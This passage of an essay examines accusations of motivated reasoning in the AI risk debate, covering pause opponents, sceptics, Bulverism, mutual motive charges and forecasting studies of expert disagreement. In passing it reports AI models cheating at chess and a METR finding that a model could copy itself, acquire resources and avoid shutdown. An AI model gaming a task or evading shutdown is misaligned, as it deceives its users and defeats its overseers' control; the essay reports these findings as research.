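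Some opponents of a pause have plainly considered it. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose argued that supporters were very unlikely to persuade enough countries to join, and would then have to either pause with too small a coalition or give up. A commenter asked whether she thought a pause was impossible or simply didn't want one. That is a reasonable question, because the first objection might disappear if more countries joined. Belrose could be wrong about the politics, but she can't fairly be accused of refusing to consider a pause.

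Two events in November 2026 provide better evidence about the companies themselves. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. The employees' pay depends on the companies' success, so this conclusion was presumably unwelcome, which counts against the idea that a salary prevents people from understanding the danger. The report doesn't show what the companies' leaders believe, or whether the employees who expect a fix have good grounds for it. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

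Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. These decisions show that its leaders had not entirely stopped considering alternatives to full speed.

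But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic may also improve its reputation by appearing careful. The announcement therefore shows that Amodei will make a modest sacrifice for safety, but not what he would do if the sacrifice were large. It also doesn't show whether the race can be stopped, since that depends on rivals and governments. Even da Rui and Fournes agree that a pause by one company is not a long-term solution.

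### Sceptics who ask for more evidence

Sceptics mostly face the opposite charge, of motivated continuation. In the discussion *How do you identify motivated cognition in other people?*, a LessWrong commenter applied the essay's terms to XiXiDu, a critic of Yudkowsky's work. XiXiDu had emphasised that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejected Yudkowsky's conclusions, which the commenter took as a sign that XiXiDu was waiting for one particular result before accepting the community's view. The commenter also accused XiXiDu of motivated stopping, for settling on the idea that something was fishy about Yudkowsky. This is thin evidence for either charge, because asking why another specialist disagrees takes little time or effort, and an honest outsider would probably do it first.

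Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make a more careful argument, without Yudkowsky's terms, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a response to calls for governments to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. Opponents of regulation made similar demands about tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, which helped to delay action and protect those industries. Casper and his colleagues value evidence highly, but they argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, such as harms that have never happened before and so have left no record to study.

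They therefore propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and list 15 goals, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. This helps to tell sceptics apart. Someone who wants better evidence before supporting strict rules should usually welcome inexpensive measures that would supply it. Someone who opposes those measures too needs another reason, such as their cost to small companies, or others may suspect that the aim is to delay regulation.

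There is a good case for demanding strong evidence. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who used to study the neuroscience of bias, discusses how far to trust expert judgment in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), another post that links to the 2007 essay. He draws on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts develop reliable intuitions when their field has stable patterns and they get plenty of practice with rapid, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters work under these conditions, but people predicting the effects of AI more capable than any so far get almost no feedback.

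Herd gives an example of the consequences. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5 per cent, which he later raised to 10, and Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares put it above 90 per cent. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for disaster to occur, while Soares listed the things that must all go right to avoid it. Both had thought hard about the question. A legislator has no obvious way to tell which of them to believe, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that depends less on how an expert frames the problem.

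Bad rules also do harm, and governments may find them hard to undo. In the comments on PauseAI's post, readers discussed the danger that the AI industry would take over any regulator, as critics say the railways did with America's Interstate Commerce Commission. That could leave the largest companies more powerful. A sceptic who worries about this has a reason to wait even without believing that AI is safe.

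None of this justifies waiting for certainty. If the danger is extinction, decisive evidence may come too late to act on, and even Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent would justify a great deal of precaution. The evidence a government needs should depend on the measure, with far less needed to require companies to report accidents than to ban the training of new models.

A demand for more evidence can lead to action, as it did in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models, partly because he thought it lacked a sound empirical basis. AI companies had lobbied hard against the bill, so his critics had grounds to suspect he was stalling. But Newsom also asked a group of experts to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, which requires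 large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The new law was weaker than SB 1047, and industry pressure may partly explain that. Still, Newsom had asked for evidence that he could get within a year, and he acted after receiving it.

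## Objections to explaining opponents by their motives

### Bulverism

Most of these charges explain a view by what its holder wants. C. S. Lewis, the British novelist and critic, objected to that kind of argument in the 1940s. He invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother told his father that he only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he could assume an opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly, without refuting him. Lewis called this Bulverism. It is a form of psychologizing, the wider habit of explaining someone's view by motive or temperament instead of answering their reasons.

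Lewis illustrates the right procedure with a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects him of wishful thinking has to check the sum first. His wishes become relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, when they might explain the error. Likewise, doctors needed evidence about smoking, not about Fisher's consulting fees, to judge whether smoking causes cancer.

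But many people can't check the sum. In the LessWrong discussion about XiXiDu, the critic of Yudkowsky, one member said that people who couldn't judge Yudkowsky's arguments should learn enough to do so. XiXiDu asked what a politician with no time to learn should do about a fringe group warning that a particle accelerator might destroy the world when all the experts saw no risk. Such a politician has to rely on testimony, so motives matter because they affect how likely a person is to call something safe when it is dangerous. The listeners in the worked example underestimated the danger because they mistook a hopeful searcher for an even-handed one.

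Readers don't have to trust researchers as much when the researchers show their work. One AI safety researcher, whose group had caught AI models cheating at chess, faced the complaint that anyone could guess the group's results from its opinions. The researcher replied that the same would be true of scientists who already believed that cigarettes cause cancer, and that they could still do good work if they reported negative results and didn't overstate their claims. The group also publishes its transcripts and code, so critics can rerun the experiments. Its motives are still relevant to its choice of experiments, because critics can't see which ones it never thought worth running.

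### Motives on both sides

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", also founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work. When their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called its arguments reasonable but found them hard to read in good faith because the company's business is to speed up AI. Another replied that the same logic applied to those who warn of extinction. This commenter said that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that extinction was very unlikely.

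Others then argued about whether these were large sums. A former MIRI intern pointed out that a researcher on one of OpenAI's safety teams could start at $310,000 to $460,000 plus shares, and that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Someone else observed that MIRI's salaries were still very high compared with almost any research job outside AI.

Barnett said he had been publicly sceptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and that he could have profited just as well by keeping quiet. He thought friends and colleagues influenced people far more than money did, and he called the case against Yudkowsky very weak. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 when he decided that making AI safe might require separate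 work, and in the early 2020s when he concluded that this work would not be finished in time.

These histories are good evidence that money did not produce either man's views, but weaker evidence about why each man still holds them. Someone who reaches a conclusion honestly and then builds a company on it gains a reason not to reopen the question. Yudkowsky's gift makes it easier for him to reverse himself, but it can't protect the reputation he has spent two decades building. There are motives on both sides, but they are not equally strong, because a billion dollars is a bigger temptation than a good salary.

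Jessica Taylor's "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) is an example of the problem Lewis described. Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that forecasts of AGI arriving soon bring in money and attention, so we should expect to hear too many of them. The incentives she described are real. But AI then advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the people she suspected of bias were closer to the truth than many who had nothing to gain.

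In a 2026 essay on motivated reasoning and AI risk, Seth Herd identifies motives for both optimism and pessimism. People would like to look forward to a bright future, but they can also grow attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as brave enough to face the worst. Herd adds in a comment that most people who worry about AI also love technology and would be delighted to conclude that AI was safe to build. Herd therefore suspects that motivated reasoning favours optimism on average. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Herd is among those worried about AI.

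### Different starting beliefs

Even a correct charge of motivated reasoning may be impossible to verify. The political scientist Andrew Little proved in "How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating" (2025) that, when we don't know what people believed beforehand, an unmotivated reasoner with different starting beliefs could have reached the same conclusions as a motivated one.

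In the worked example, each signal doubled or halved the odds, and the motivated searcher stopped after one more signal of safety than of danger, or five more of danger than of safety. Suppose a second searcher has no stake in the answer and requires odds of 8:1 for either verdict, but began by thinking the technology four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. One signal of safety takes her from 4:1 to 8:1, and she stops. To conclude that the technology is dangerous, she must move the odds of danger from 1:4 to 8:1, a factor of 32, which takes five more signals of danger than of safety. The two searchers therefore stop at the same point whatever evidence arrives.

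An observer could tell whether people are reasoning from their wishes or their prior beliefs by asking for their odds before they start. Celniker and Ditto (2024) similarly measured both what people already believed and what they wanted to be true in "Of Preferences and Priors". They found that wishes had a separate effect on how people rated the methods of scientific studies.

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, propose a test based on order. The order in which a perfectly rational person hears two pieces of information shouldn't affect their final belief, but it may affect someone's belief if the first piece gives them a motive to resist the second. They randomised when participants learned who had endorsed a ballot proposition. A similar experiment could present the case for AI risk to engineers either before or after telling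 them that accepting it would mean giving up a project. In the public dispute, no one randomised whether people took their jobs or read the arguments first, and few people wrote down how likely they thought the risk was beforehand.

Accusers are also poor judges of their own fairness. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, a pattern they called the bias blind spot. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne applied this finding to disagreement in "Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)" (2015). People often keep a disputed belief by deciding that those who disagree are biased. This is reasonable only if they have good grounds for thinking themselves less biased. Looking inward and finding no bias is poor evidence, since their opponents can do the same.

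### What accusations do to a discussion

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, thinks most accusations of bias do more harm than good. In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), he points out that anyone can find a bias to explain any position. Supporters of colonising the moon can be accused of watching too much science fiction, and opponents of being Luddites. Each side notices the biases that work against it and dismisses those in its favour. When researchers showed partisans a video on Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, each camp thought it favoured the other.

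It is also unclear whom to distrust, because the people with more at stake may also know more. A teacher has more at stake than a plumber in an argument about teachers' pay, but probably knows more about teaching. Engineers at an AI company are in the same position, since they own shares in the company and see closely what its models can do. Critics can call them compromised when they are reassuring and well informed when they are alarmed, or just as easily do the reverse.

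Alexander adds that the accused person can do nothing useful in response. Someone told that a belief comes from their upbringing can re-examine it, but if it still seems right, they can only shrug or return the accusation. The Mechanize exchange went much this way. One participant, who admired the essay, regretted that readers had written only one comment on its substance and a great many about money. In 2022, Rob Bensinger attributed AI researchers' silence to embarrassment. The following year, in his guidelines "Elements of Rationalist Discourse", he asked people to keep their attention on the question itself.

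Herd sees the danger of polarisation but also worries about silence. If people believe that motivated reasoning is distorting a debate but won't say so in public, everyone else has to judge the debate without that information. As a compromise, Herd proposes that people who mention the other side's motives also mention their own side's. This makes the accusation less hostile but no easier to check.

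Alexander's exceptions are more useful because they depend on whether the listener learns anything. He considers it fair to point out a bias that would surprise people, such as a drug company paying for a study of its own drug. Pointing out a bias is also fair if the accuser can quantify it or suggest a less biased source. By the first test, it was reasonable to tell readers of "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" what its authors do for a living. The last test is hard to pass in AI, because most people who know the subject well have worked for a company, a safety group or a campaign.

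He is more sympathetic to people who look for their own biases. He suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met treated him badly, so he reads communist books and looks for the best arguments in them. This is a practical remedy for motivated stopping because it reopens the search without requiring him to decide how biased he was.

### Whether longer searches bring agreement

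If motivated stopping explained most of the disagreement about AI risk, people who were paid to keep investigating should come to agree more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives this idea some support, because those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. But people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety, so their lack of concern may have come first.

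The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a better test in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (March 2024). The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, found partly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

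The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, mostly for hourly pay. The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views.

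They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. The medians moved very little:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's small change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like a sceptical argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

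Ignorance of the other side's case can't explain the disagreement, because in a final survey each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group had. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both saw about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

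Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the gap to broader outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the belief that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. Little showed that an observer could mistake such differences in starting beliefs for differences in motive.

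The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of danger would change their minds. One example was a finding by METR, which tests AI models, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They asked for evidence that might arrive by 2030 and said in advance how they would respond, which is hard to reconcile with motivated continuation. However, the researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions about such evidence would close the gap by only about 5 per cent on average.

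Arithmetic partly explains why the sceptics moved so little. A person who honestly puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1 per cent, since otherwise the estimate should already be higher. The sceptics' stubbornness is therefore weak evidence of bias. The concerned group had much more room to move, and a very informative discussion could easily have lowered some of their estimates a lot.

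Herd's estimates of the effects of bias, which are largely guesswork, suggest that bias was not the only cause of the gap between the two groups. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median odds were about 1 to 4 and the sceptical group's about 1 to 830, roughly 200 times lower. If bias had pulled both groups equally far from the same fair estimate, each would have been wrong by a factor of about 14. Herd guesses that bias shifts a typical person's odds by a factor of about 7, and those of a motivated person in an echo chamber by about 45. Bias alone could therefore explain the gap only if these careful, well-paid participants were much more biased than ordinary people.

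The study has limits as a test of motivated stopping. Participants may not have kept an open mind during their eighty hours of reading. In a 2006 experiment by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people with strong views spent longer on arguments they disliked, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them. The organisers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, and hardly any of the sceptics had careers that depended on AI, so we can infer little from the results about the head of an AI company. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the researchers themselves leave open how much of the disagreement comes from motivated thinking.

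The same thing had happened in 2022, when the institute held a larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely where they had less fear of being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years. That fits the explanation, but we would also expect it from someone who sincerely believes that AI is manageable now and will be lethal later.

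It is fairly normal for experts' views to change little when they argue. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer.

Most of the 2023 study's questions won't have answers until 2030, but some from the 2022 tournament have already been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* found that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. Yet the institute's *Assessing Near-Term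 Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate across all 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025. People can underestimate AI progress without wishing to, by assuming that the world changes slowly, an assumption that works well on most subjects.

### Signs of motivated stopping in other people

The LessWrong commenter who applied the essay's terms to XiXiDu in 2010 used a list of five signs, each with a rating. All five signs have innocent explanations.

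| Sign | Commenter's rating | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing a quick, easy test | Strong evidence of motivated stopping | The test would be misleading. A polite chatbot tells us little about how a much more capable AI would behave. |
| Favouring only difficult tests, especially impossible ones | Moderate evidence of motivated continuation | No easy test could settle the question. |
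| Waiting for one particular result | Moderate evidence of motivated continuation | The result is due soon and acting now would be hard to undo. |
| Overlooking an obvious third option | Very strong evidence of motivated stopping | The person never thought of it, or rejected it years ago. |
| Opposing a plausible third option | Weak evidence of motivated stopping | The person knows of a flaw, as Belrose believed she did with a pause. |

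The commenter admitted that people easily miss a third option, so it is odd to rate that sign the highest. Nancy Lebovitz, whose question had prompted the list, added that people may fail to think a matter through because they are careless, are repeating what they have often heard, or don't consider it worth much effort. None of these reasons requires a strong wish for one answer.

Another participant thought people should avoid such accusations even when they were true, because they sound like personal attacks and make everyone defensive. Someone replied that nobody can improve without learning where they went wrong, and that saying someone hasn't thought a question through is different from attacking their motives. That distinction is sound, but it makes the word "motivated" unnecessary, because if XiXiDu had missed an argument, his critics could have told him what it was.

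Lebovitz recommended that people who accuse someone of motivated reasoning explain the signs they see when they make the charge, so that others can discuss it and it feels less like an insult. A fair accuser would have to say which question the person stopped investigating, what evidence the person could easily have obtained at the time, and why someone with the same starting beliefs but no stake in the answer would have wanted that evidence. The accuser should also say what would prove the charge wrong.

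The best evidence of motivated reasoning would come from comparing how the same person behaves when the answer is likely to be welcome and when it is not. Suppose critics accuse an AI company of routinely running two days of extra tests when a model's first safety results are bad, but releasing the model at once when they are good. The critics could support the accusation with the company's own records, and its managers could rebut it by showing that they had ordered the same tests after good results too.
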